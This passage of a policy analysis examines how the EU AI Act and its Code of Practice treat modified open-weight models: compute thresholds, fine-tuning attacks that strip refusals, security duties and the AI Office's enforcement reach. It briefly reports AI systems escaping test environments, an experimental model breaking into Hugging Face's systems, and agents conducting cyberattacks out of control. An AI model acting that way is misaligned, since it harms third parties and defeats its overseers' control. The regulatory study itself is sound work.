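A high threshold also exempts most harmless modifications. Williams and colleagues warn that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. Some might leave the market, and others might ignore the rules because they expect no enforcement. If every fine-tune counted as significant until its maker proved otherwise, many thousands of people would need to run tests, and few of them know how.

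More modifications may also exceed the threshold in future. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial run may have accounted for 40% of the computation behind OpenAI's o1. If another company had done that later training, it would have used two-thirds as much computation as the initial run, or twice the threshold.

The main objection is that compute is a poor guide to danger below the threshold. Hacker and Holweg point to emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour widely and unexpectedly. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) raise the same objection in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, citing knowledge editing, which alters particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering, which adjusts its internal signals while it runs. Both can change behaviour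 substantially with almost no computation. Quantization involves no training. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that removing a skill or knowledge is much easier than adding it, so the same computation can have very different effects.

In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) draw on their experience of advising and running businesses that use AI. They say modifiers may struggle to estimate the figures needed to apply the threshold without information from the original developer. This is a problem near the threshold, but not for the typical fine-tune, which is thousands of times below it. A more serious weakness is that the regulator has to rely largely on the modifier's records, because a finished set of weights doesn't show how many operations went into changing it.

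Compute may also be getting less reliable as a guide to the capabilities of whole models. Hacker and Holweg warn that progress in distillation and reinforcement learning may soon make high compute thresholds obsolete, citing DeepSeek's models as an example. This weakens fixed thresholds most, because better methods produce more capability from the same amount of compute. The one-third threshold adjusts to some extent, since it falls when the original model takes less compute to train, but better methods also let modifiers do more with less compute.

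On balance, the threshold is a sensible way to decide who should document a modification and publish a summary of the data. The Commission also uses it to decide who should check whether a model has become dangerous, and it works badly for that purpose.

### Other ways to draw the line

Williams and colleagues distinguish specific criteria, such as an amount of compute, from general ones, such as whether a modifier has reason to believe the change makes the risk unacceptable. Specific criteria are clearer but must be updated often as techniques change. General criteria follow the law's purpose more closely but leave people less sure whether the law applies to them.

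Their own proposal combines the two. Someone who modified a model covered by the law would have duties if they had intentionally or knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way, or had other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would have to register, and either show that the risk had not become unacceptable or take measures to reduce it.

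This test works well for the hobbyist, who clearly knows that the refusals are gone. It does less about accidental damage, because a company that unknowingly weakens a model's refusals may have no reason to suspect a problem. Williams and colleagues don't recommend adopting the test yet. They would start with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers, and regulate modifiers if enough harm from modified models appears. But they also find such harm hard to trace, so a regulator could wait a long time for evidence that already exists but that nobody has connected to a modification.

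Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but let a consequence scan override it. The scan borrows from an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, likely and detectable they are. It would also apply to changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to a new set of documents. An ordinary company archive would normally raise no concern, but the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would. Every modifier would have to do at least a brief scan, which is a new burden but much smaller than full testing.

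Under the wider arrangement, called federated compliance, the original provider and the modifier each test their own version. The results would also help courts decide who is liable. The original provider is liable if its own model produces the harmful output too often for chance to explain, and the two may share liability if both contributed. EU countries have until December 2026 to adopt the revised product liability rules, which cover death, injury and damage to consumers' property or data. The rules could give businesses a good reason to test, but they are unlikely to influence an anonymous uploader, because a victim would first have to find the uploader.

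Afdideh and colleagues classify 48 modification techniques by what changes, why, with what data, for how long, how much of the model is affected and what kind of model it is. A regulator could use these categories in a registration form, since the term "fine-tuning" alone conveys very little. But the classification doesn't determine whether a change is significant, and it relies on the purpose the modifier declares, so someone who had removed a model's refusals could declare a more innocent purpose.

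The table applies three of these tests to the hard cases.

| Modification | One-third threshold | Hacker and Holweg | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed and model published | Misses it | Caught if the scan finds a major risk and the supply is commercial | Caught if the law covers the original model |
| Specialist biology data added | Misses it | Caught if the scan finds a major risk | Caught if the firm has reason to expect unacceptable risk |
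| Two models merged | Unclear | Depends on the scan | Depends on what the person knows |
| Chain of small changes | Misses it if each step counts separately | Caught at a step where a major risk appears | Caught at a step where someone knows of the risk |
| New model trained by distillation | Doesn't apply, as the model has its own provider | Treated as a new model | Probably outside the test |
| Private criminal use | Misses it | Misses it, as nobody supplies the model | Covered in theory, but the criminal won't register |

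### Whether California's SB 53 covers fine-tuning

California approaches the problem differently in SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a frontier developer is a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this count of operations includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

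Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), a frontier developer must train a frontier model and have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Fine-tuning is a form of training, but a company that uses 10^20 operations to fine-tune another company's model does not meet the threshold unless the original developer's computation counts as its own. The more natural reading is that SB 53 counts only a developer's own computation, which excludes most people who fine-tune someone else's model.

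Lawyers differ on which companies the law covers. Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, reads it more broadly, as targeting companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train, fine-tune or deploy a frontier model. Even this reading would leave out hobbyists and most start-ups. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, only large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, while smaller ones have a lighter reporting duty.

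The definition is least clear for a model just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total passes 10^26, though neither company used that much itself. The model may then be a frontier model without a frontier developer, unless the first company's operations also count toward the second's total.

Few open-weight models are likely to raise this question. The model in the worked example took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so a modifier would need to add about 29 times that amount to reach 10^26. The original model would not count as a frontier model under SB 53. The EU's 10^25 presumption covers more of the original models, but EU law still leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer when a modification uses little compute.

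## What the Code of Practice requires of the original developer

If a small modification doesn't make the modifier a provider, any duty to guard against it falls on the company that trained the model. The fourth premise is that this company's duties cover such modifications well enough. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives the most detailed account of those duties. Independent experts wrote the code, which is voluntary, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The chapter sets out ten commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, from planning before release to reporting serious incidents after it.

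The chapter binds only companies that sign it and have such a model. Its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They were writing for the kind of small group that people who favor supervising a few developers have in mind.

Signing the Code is a way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, though the chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) both overstate the benefit by calling it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company following the Code obeys the law. The European Commission's guidelines reserve this presumption for harmonised technical standards. But the Commission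 says that for signatories it will focus on whether they follow the Code, so the chapter's wording matters a good deal in practice.

### Where downstream modifiers appear

The chapter mentions downstream modifiers only twice, and neither passage gives them any duties. Recital (e), in the introduction, recognises the importance of cooperating with modifiers, licensees and companies that build products to assess and reduce systemic risk, and suggests agreements to share information. Measure 9.1 asks signatories to tell modifiers and others where to report serious incidents.

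An agreement to share information is realistic with a known business partner, but not with someone who downloads a model under an invented name. Moonshot, for example, authorised Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 and could have asked for test results in return.

It is harder to determine whether a copy altered by someone else counts as a version of the developer's own model. The glossary by Samwald and colleagues includes versions fine-tuned for different purposes and versions with few or no safeguards, but doesn't specify who must have made them. The European Commission's guidelines seem narrower. They treat later development as part of the same model when the provider does or commissions it, and add that "different considerations apply" when someone else modifies the model. Several duties that apply after release depend on which reading is right.

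### Before and during training

Suppose a European company that has signed the Code plans to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and publish the weights. Under the guidelines, it should estimate that figure before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks. Within four weeks of notifying, it must approve a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce risks. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

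The AI Office can therefore learn about the model early enough to ask about data filtering, the safeguard that best survives fine-tuning and is hardest to add later. The guidelines also encourage informal cooperation during training. But the chapter does not require the company to filter out dangerous knowledge. Measure 5.1 lists data filtering as an example of a safeguard, and its only illustration is removing data that could teach a model undesirable habits, such as giving a false account of its reasoning.

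In its framework, the company must also define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and describe the safeguards it would need at each one. The company chooses the tiers itself, but at least one must be higher than the model has reached. CSET thinks making the company choose early offers some protection, because it can't then relax its standards just before a launch. AI Frontiers would prefer regulators to set limits eventually, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does by allowing less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. Leaving the choice to the company is riskier with open weights, because a company that finds it has set a tier too high can't take back a model it has already released.

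### Testing what modifiers could do

Before release, the company must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Appendix 1.3.3 lists factors that can contribute to them, including the developer's release strategy, the model's "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", and how many malicious people might misuse the model and how capable they are. A plan to publish the weights therefore counts in the assessment before anyone has altered the model.

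The chapter by Samwald and colleagues comes closest to regulating later modification in Measure 5.1, which requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks. It also requires companies to take their release strategy into account. Refusals as easy to remove as GLM-5.3's would not seem robust by any ordinary standard, but the word "sufficiently" ties the requirement to the risk. A model that is no help to hackers doesn't need refusals that withstand fine-tuning. If a model is very capable, the company may not be able to put any adequate safeguard in the weights.

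Appendix 3 covers how to test this. The company's testers must be at least as good as likely misusers at getting dangerous performance out of the model, and the appendix lists fine-tuning as one method. They must also test how well the safeguards withstand attacks of this kind. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too.

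This is close to OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, the only such test Casper and colleagues knew of. Other signatories may have run one and told only the AI Office, since they have to publish summaries of their reports only in limited circumstances, as CSET points out.

The chapter doesn't specify how much money testers should assume a misuser has. A rough guide is its definition of an outside thief, used for security, as a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. At $3 per chip-hour, that budget would buy more than 330,000 hours, or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP at the speed in the Commission's example. That is at most 6% of the training compute of any model above 10^25 FLOP, so such an attacker would stay far below the one-third threshold, and the model's original developer could afford to simulate the attack.

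A signatory can skip some of this work, including the outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and must not raise a materially different risk scenario. Models already on the market when the Code came out can serve as references without having gone through the chapter's assessment. The condition about risk scenarios should normally prevent a company from using an older closed model as the reference for an equally capable open-weight one, because outsiders can fine-tune away only the open-weight model's safeguards.

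### Deciding whether to publish

Suppose the company's framework requires any model that can complete 50% of a set of simulated cyberattacks to have safeguards that resist removal. The version the company plans to publish completes 5% of them, because it refuses most. It completes 35% with its refusals removed and 42% after adversarial fine-tuning.

Measure 4.1 adds a safety margin to allow for later improvements in capability, for testers failing to bring out the model's full capabilities, and for people bypassing or removing the safeguards. The company chooses the size of the margin, which must be appropriate for the risk. A margin of ten points would bring the result to 52%, so the company would need safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that safeguards against using a model for hacking can do this. If the company kept the model closed, it could try to meet the same standard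 with filters, monitoring and account bans.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as holding the model back, restricting its availability, or adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. The chapter lists licences as one way to restrict availability, though the developer of an open-weight model often can't detect when someone breaches one. Measure 4.2 also mentions withdrawing or recalling a model, but this doesn't remove private copies once the weights are public.

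Measure 5.1 suggests a compromise in which the developer withholds the weights "initially". The developer could offer the model through its own service for three months, study how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Z.ai, which hasn't signed the Code, did something similar with GLM-5.3 for less than two weeks. Such a delay gives the developer no control once the weights are published.

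The Code does not make it entirely clear that the company would have to repeat the full assessment when it moved from its own service to publishing the weights. Measure 7.6 requires an update when a model's capabilities, tendencies or "affordances" change materially, and the appendix discusses release strategy under affordances and other sources of risk. But the company has to complete the update in advance only if the cause is "a deliberate change to a model". It could argue that publishing the same weights changes who has access to the model, not the model itself. That argument looks weak, because Samwald and colleagues ask for the chapter to be read in light of its purpose and Measure 4.2 applies to the decision to make a model available, but an explicit rule would be better.

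The deadline for reporting to the AI Office is a more serious weakness. A signatory must submit a Safety and Security Model Report, containing the test results and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, by the time it places the model on the market, so the report can arrive as late as the day of release. The signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after that if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim version.

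A three-week delay in submitting the report is tolerable for a closed model because the company can still change or suspend the service. For an open-weight model, the AI Office could find an error in the report after thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Requiring developers to submit the report some weeks before they publish weights would fix this without affecting closed developers.

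### After the weights are public

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model after release and gives eleven examples of how to do it. Signatories can still use many of these methods for an open-weight model, though the methods depend on what other people choose to reveal.

| Way of monitoring | What it can detect once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Searching software repositories, forums and known malware | Altered versions and misuse that leave public traces |
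| Bug bounties, feedback and reporting forms | Problems that users or researchers decide to report |
| Public leaderboards and work with academics | Improvements in versions that modifiers submit or publish |
| Logging what users ask and what the model answers | Misuse of the developer's own service only |
| Collecting reports of breached use restrictions | Breaches that somebody else has discovered |

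Publishing the weights does help with one part of this measure. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model, and the chapter lets them do this through a public download. Outsiders can then test fine-tuning attacks without asking permission, and may find weaknesses the company missed.

The company can also act on some of what it learns, for example by publishing a version with better safeguards. Measure 5.1 also suggests offering tools that help others reduce the risk. Mistral's screening model is one such tool, and a standard safety test for modifiers could be another, though neither would stop deliberate misuse.

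Samwald and colleagues define this monitoring as lasting until the developer retires the model "from being made available on the market". This definition is easy to apply to a closed model, which stops working for everyone when its developer switches it off. But if the European company deletes its page after two years while other accounts still offer the weights, it is unclear whether the company must keep monitoring the model.

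Now suppose a stranger publishes a version without refusals, and a gang uses it to disable a hospital network. Under Commitment 9, the company must look for such incidents in police reports, the media and other public sources. Once it knows of its model's involvement, or has good reason to suspect it, the deadlines for an initial report depend on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
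- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

These deadlines apply if the company's model led to the harm "directly or indirectly". This suggests that incidents involving altered copies should be reported, although the glossary leaves some doubt. The company has to report only to the best of its knowledge, however, and it may know little. Under the chapter, the report should include a root cause analysis, covering what the attacker typed and what the model produced. The developer of a closed model may have logs of this, but if the gang ran a downloaded copy, only the gang has a record, and police may not even be able to tell which model it used.

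The developer might also have to update its Model Report, which must state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. For an open-weight model, one obvious condition is that somebody produces a much more dangerous fine-tune. An update would alert the AI Office and might lead the developer to withhold its next model.

### Whether the developer must foresee small modifications

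The European Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't foresee the effects of larger modifications. But some smaller modifications may be just as hard to predict, so this reasoning doesn't imply that the provider must foresee the effects of all of them.

The Code still requires developers to anticipate certain small modifications. They must test fine-tuning attacks and consider the removal of guardrails, so a signatory that published a model without considering either could hardly call the result unforeseeable. Under Recital (b), signatories should also consider what software others may build around the model and how much computing power they may give it, as far as this is reasonably foreseeable.

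Developers can realistically test a much narrower range of modifications than the threshold allows. At the chip speed and price used earlier, a modification just below the threshold would cost about $5.6 million for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and about $112 million for one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI imagined an attacker with a budget in the millions, which is roughly enough for the first modification but far too little for the second. Because the threshold is relative, the range of modifications that don't create a new provider grows with the size of the model.

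Spending more on tests wouldn't remove the uncertainty either. Even Z.ai underestimated how much its own training would improve GLM-5.3's cyber skill, and a developer knows far less about what strangers will do with its model over several years than about its own training.

The Code can fairly be read as requiring the developer to anticipate well-known modifications that take few resources, such as removing refusals, adding public specialist data, or connecting the model to tools, but not to predict each modifier's work or techniques that nobody has invented yet. This leaves a gap if someone finds an unexpected way to make a model much more dangerous with little compute. The original developer may have done everything the Code requires, and the modifier is probably not a provider by the usual indicator. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant enough to make the modifier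 a provider, but only after the altered model had appeared.

### How an open release ends other companies' security duties

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Samwald and colleagues list measures such as registering every device that stores the weights, encrypting the weights, running background checks on staff who can access them, and running models in isolated environments so that they can't copy themselves elsewhere.

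For an open-weight model, these duties end when the weights become public, since there is no point in guarding a file that anyone can download. The wording doesn't specify who publishes the weights, so if a thief posted a closed model's weights online, these duties would apparently end for that model too.

A second rule exempts even a closed model from all of Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights the public can download. Suppose three companies have closed models that score 300, 320 and 340 on an agreed test, and the best open-weight model scores 290. All three companies have security duties. If another developer then publishes the weights of a model that scores 330, the first two companies' models become exempt that day, but the third company must still protect its own. The new model's developer no longer has security duties for it, because its weights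 are public.

The developer that publishes the weights need not have signed the Code or tested its model, so a Chinese company's release can end an American signatory's security duties. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the comparison as one with open-weight models "available on the market". That wording might exclude a model whose developer had kept it out of the EU, but Commitment 6 itself refers only to public download.

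If open-weight models take four to seven months to overtake a new closed model, its developer has security duties under the Code for about that long after release. The developer of a closed model that is already behind the best open-weight model at release may have no such duties.

The chapter doesn't explain the exemption, but the likely reasons are sensible. A thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free, and requiring strong security for every old model would take money and staff away from protecting the newest ones.

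That reasoning works only if the open-weight model is better at the capabilities a thief would want. Commitment 6 doesn't specify which "capabilities" to compare. Kimi K3, for example, was weaker at writing exploits than its general ranking suggested, so a closed model could be behind it overall but much better at hacking. Elsewhere, the chapter has signatories compare models separately for each systemic risk. Doing the same here would keep the exemption from covering a model with dangerous capabilities that no open-weight model yet matches.

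The likely rationale also fits theft better than other security failures. Commitment 6 includes protection against staff who sabotage a model and against models that escape their test environment. An insider who secretly alters a model used by millions of people can do harm even if a more capable model is freely available. When OpenAI's experimental model broke into Hugging Face's systems, the damage didn't depend on how many other models had the same abilities.

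A company that uses the exemption still has all its other duties under the chapter and must meet the AI Act's requirement for adequate cybersecurity. It also has commercial reasons to guard its weights. But it can stop following the Code's detailed security measures and still comply with the Code. A company that treats a model as "similarly safe or safer" must justify this in its Model Report. The chapter does not require a similar justification for using this exemption, so the AI Office may have to ask for one.

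### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. The number of signatories doesn't indicate how many have duties under the Safety and Security chapter, because companies without a systemic-risk model can also sign.

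Meta refused to sign the Code. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta was concerned that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe. The list of signatories did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai or any other Chinese developer of leading open-weight models. Nor did it include Cursor, which may have become a provider by modifying one of Moonshot's models. The Commission notes that new signatures can take time to appear.

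Four of the nine main publishers of capable open weights have signed the Code: Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Its provisions on fine-tuning attacks and staged release matter most for the strongest open-weight models, whose developers have not agreed to follow them.

The AI Act still applies to a company that hasn't signed the Code, if it places a model on the EU market. The European Commission says that a free and open-source licence doesn't remove any duties for a systemic-risk model. The company must assess and reduce systemic risks and report to the AI Office on what it has done. The Commission expects it to explain why its measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. A non-signatory could argue that another approach to tampering works as well as Measure 5.1, but it would have to present evidence.

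Companies that have not signed the Code may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission says it will typically need more detail from them, including about modifications made throughout a model's life. An open-weight developer can describe its own changes and those its business partners have told it about. It would know little more about most of the derivatives on a model hub than the AI Office could learn from their model pages.

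## Whether the AI Office can reach developers abroad and weights already copied

The fifth premise is that the regulator can reach the original developer and its model. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that haven't signed the Code, so any supervision of them has to rest on the AI Act itself. The Act legally applies to a provider in Beijing as it does to one in Paris, but the AI Office still needs a way to make a foreign company comply, and it needs to act while an order can still affect the model.

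### What the open-source exemption lifts

The Act has fewer requirements for providers who give their models away. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a provider doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or supply information to businesses that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative there either. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because public weights reveal little about the data used to train them.

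To qualify for the exemption, the provider must use a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires very large businesses to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama models fall outside the exemption even though people often call them open source.

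The provider also can't charge for the model, or make users buy support or hand over personal data to get it. It can sell optional services, so Z.ai could apparently publish a model's weights and still charge for access to its own hosted copy. Finally, the provider must publish the model's weights, a description of its architecture and information on how to use it.

The guidelines allow some safety measures. A licence can forbid uses that would seriously threaten public safety, and a provider can verify people's identities before they download the model, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The provider would then know who received the first copies. But the licence must allow those people to pass the model on, so the provider would soon lose track of who has it.

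The exemption for free models rests partly on the idea that a provider who publishes the weights and explains the model has already been transparent, so formal documentation adds less. Because transparency doesn't make a dangerous model safe, the exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, whose providers keep every duty, including the duty to appoint a representative. For other free models, the exemption removes the one duty that would give the AI Office someone inside the EU to deal with.

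### Which leading models fall below 10^25 FLOP

Whether a leading open-weight model can benefit from the exemption depends largely on its training compute. The table estimates that compute by applying C ≈ 6 × P × D to developers' published figures, counting only active parameters.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
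| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 billion | about 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |

Only Llama's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Llama uses all its parameters for every token, while the Chinese models use a small fraction of theirs and so need much less compute to train.

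These estimates are somewhat low because they leave out reinforcement learning and the computation used to make private synthetic data. GLM-5 would need almost 50% more computation to reach the 10^25 threshold. GLM-5.3, from the same series, had far more reinforcement learning and may have reached it. The next generation probably will, because a model with 50 billion active parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens, which is within the range these developers already use.

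GLM-5.3 might be capable enough to count as a systemic-risk model even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. But under the current rules, a developer whose model falls below that threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, so the Commission itself would have to designate the model.

The Commission could also adjust the threshold or add benchmarks under Article 51(3). A benchmark for cyberattacks would fit models like GLM-5.3 much better than a count of operations does.

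### How a model published abroad reaches the EU market

A developer can place a model on the EU market without having an office or paying customers in Europe. The European Commission considers a Chinese company to have done so when it uploads a new model to a public hub where Europeans can download it.

A model can also reach the EU indirectly, when an American company builds it into an app and sells the app in Germany. The Chinese developer is still the provider unless it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including for products built on the model. If it has, the American company becomes the provider.

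Tencent, another Chinese developer, published a licence of this kind for Hunyuan-Large in 2024. It states that it does not apply in the EU, and forbids people to use, modify or distribute the model there. Meta's terms for Llama 4 are less restrictive, because they withhold rights from people who live in the EU and companies based there but let Europeans use products that contain the model. An American company could therefore sell Europeans an app built on Llama 4, so Meta probably hasn't excluded the EU clearly enough to avoid being the provider.

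A clause like Tencent's is easy to add and doesn't stop anybody in Europe from downloading the model. A French start-up that ignored the clause and sold a product built on the model would breach the licence and become the model's provider. It couldn't use the open-source exemption, because a licence that bars Europeans isn't open-source. If Europeans ran the model themselves, there might be no provider.

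The Commission could argue that a developer hasn't excluded the EU if people there can still download the file. Its guidelines don't specify whether the developer must also block those downloads.

### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as a sequence of increasingly strong measures:

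1. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code (Article 92).
3. It can require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for those violations. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover.

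According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with a technical discussion with the provider and may use its enforcement powers when discussion isn't enough. Christoph adds that if a provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding.

These powers work well against a company that needs European customers. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud services in Europe and would have a good deal to lose. A developer that gives its weights away and earns its money in China could ignore a fine, and the Commission would find little in Europe to seize. The Commission could still cut off the developer's European business, but that threat is weak if the developer has hardly any business there.

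Many older models are also out of reach for now. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Those models include Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.

The 2027 deadline may cover some newer models too. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by further training Kimi K2, which it had published in July 2025. The European Commission counts a provider's further training of its own model as part of that model's life, and applies the 2027 deadline to the whole of that life. Moonshot could therefore argue that it has until 2027 to comply for Kimi K2.5, by which time the model will be of little interest to people worried about frontier models.

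The AI Office has a small staff for its workload. In June 2026 it had more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit had technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the staff using the new powers. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Office was adding 38 more people to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek.

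It isn't clear how far these figures overlap. Even if they don't, the Office would have about 80 people for this work. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the Office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the Office, and people who work for model providers can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer at a Chinese laboratory could in principle use the tool, though at considerable personal risk.

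### Whether Chinese developers received the first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the requests that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

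More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety, specifically how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. An open-weight developer would have little to report about theft or monitoring once its weights were public.

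The Commission hasn't named the recipients. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying they are across the world. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman mentioned the US, Europe and Asia. Asia could mean China, but it could also mean Japan or South Korea.

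Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese developers received requests. Virkkunen said that the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, cites a report that most went to companies without such contact. The leading Chinese developers hadn't signed the Code, so one would expect the Commission to ask companies like them. At least one probably received a request, but the Commission has not confirmed this for any of them.

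Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients but notes that the full list isn't public. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has not confirmed whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a formal request in that round, so unofficial lists are poor evidence of who was asked.

According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it ignores that too. The action reported since August has mostly concerned American companies. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control.

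*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to have the Commission follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also ask the EU to check what providers report about their compute, because the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. Such checks would be particularly useful for Chinese models just below 10^25 FLOP.

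### Testing models without the developer's help

The EU can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but testing a closed model takes longer. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, but The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 only in September, after a process that began in spring.

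By October, EU agencies were evaluating Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*. The aim is to find out what the different technologies can and can't do, according to Chang (2026), in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*. An agency that runs a model on its own machines also avoids showing the developer what it is testing for.

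In July, the European Commission (2026) announced that ENISA and the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, would build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity. The Commission also plans a separate evaluation centre, which should be running in 2027, to support the AI Office.

Tests like these could give the Commission independent evidence for designating a model as a systemic risk, whatever its developer reports about compute. But without the developer's cooperation, testing can begin only once the weights are public, so the tests don't help the Commission act before the model spreads.

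### What a withdrawal order would change

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model, and three months later it proves to be very good at breaking into hospital networks. The developer won't discuss the problem, so the Commission orders it to withdraw the model. For AI systems, the Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which aims to get the system back or disable it for those who already have it. Even a recall would not retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

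| What exists after three months | Likely effect of the order |
|---|---|
| The developer's own download page | The developer can remove it or block Europeans |
| The developer's own paid service | The developer can close it to European customers |
| Services run by other companies | The order doesn't bind them, but those with European customers might drop the model |
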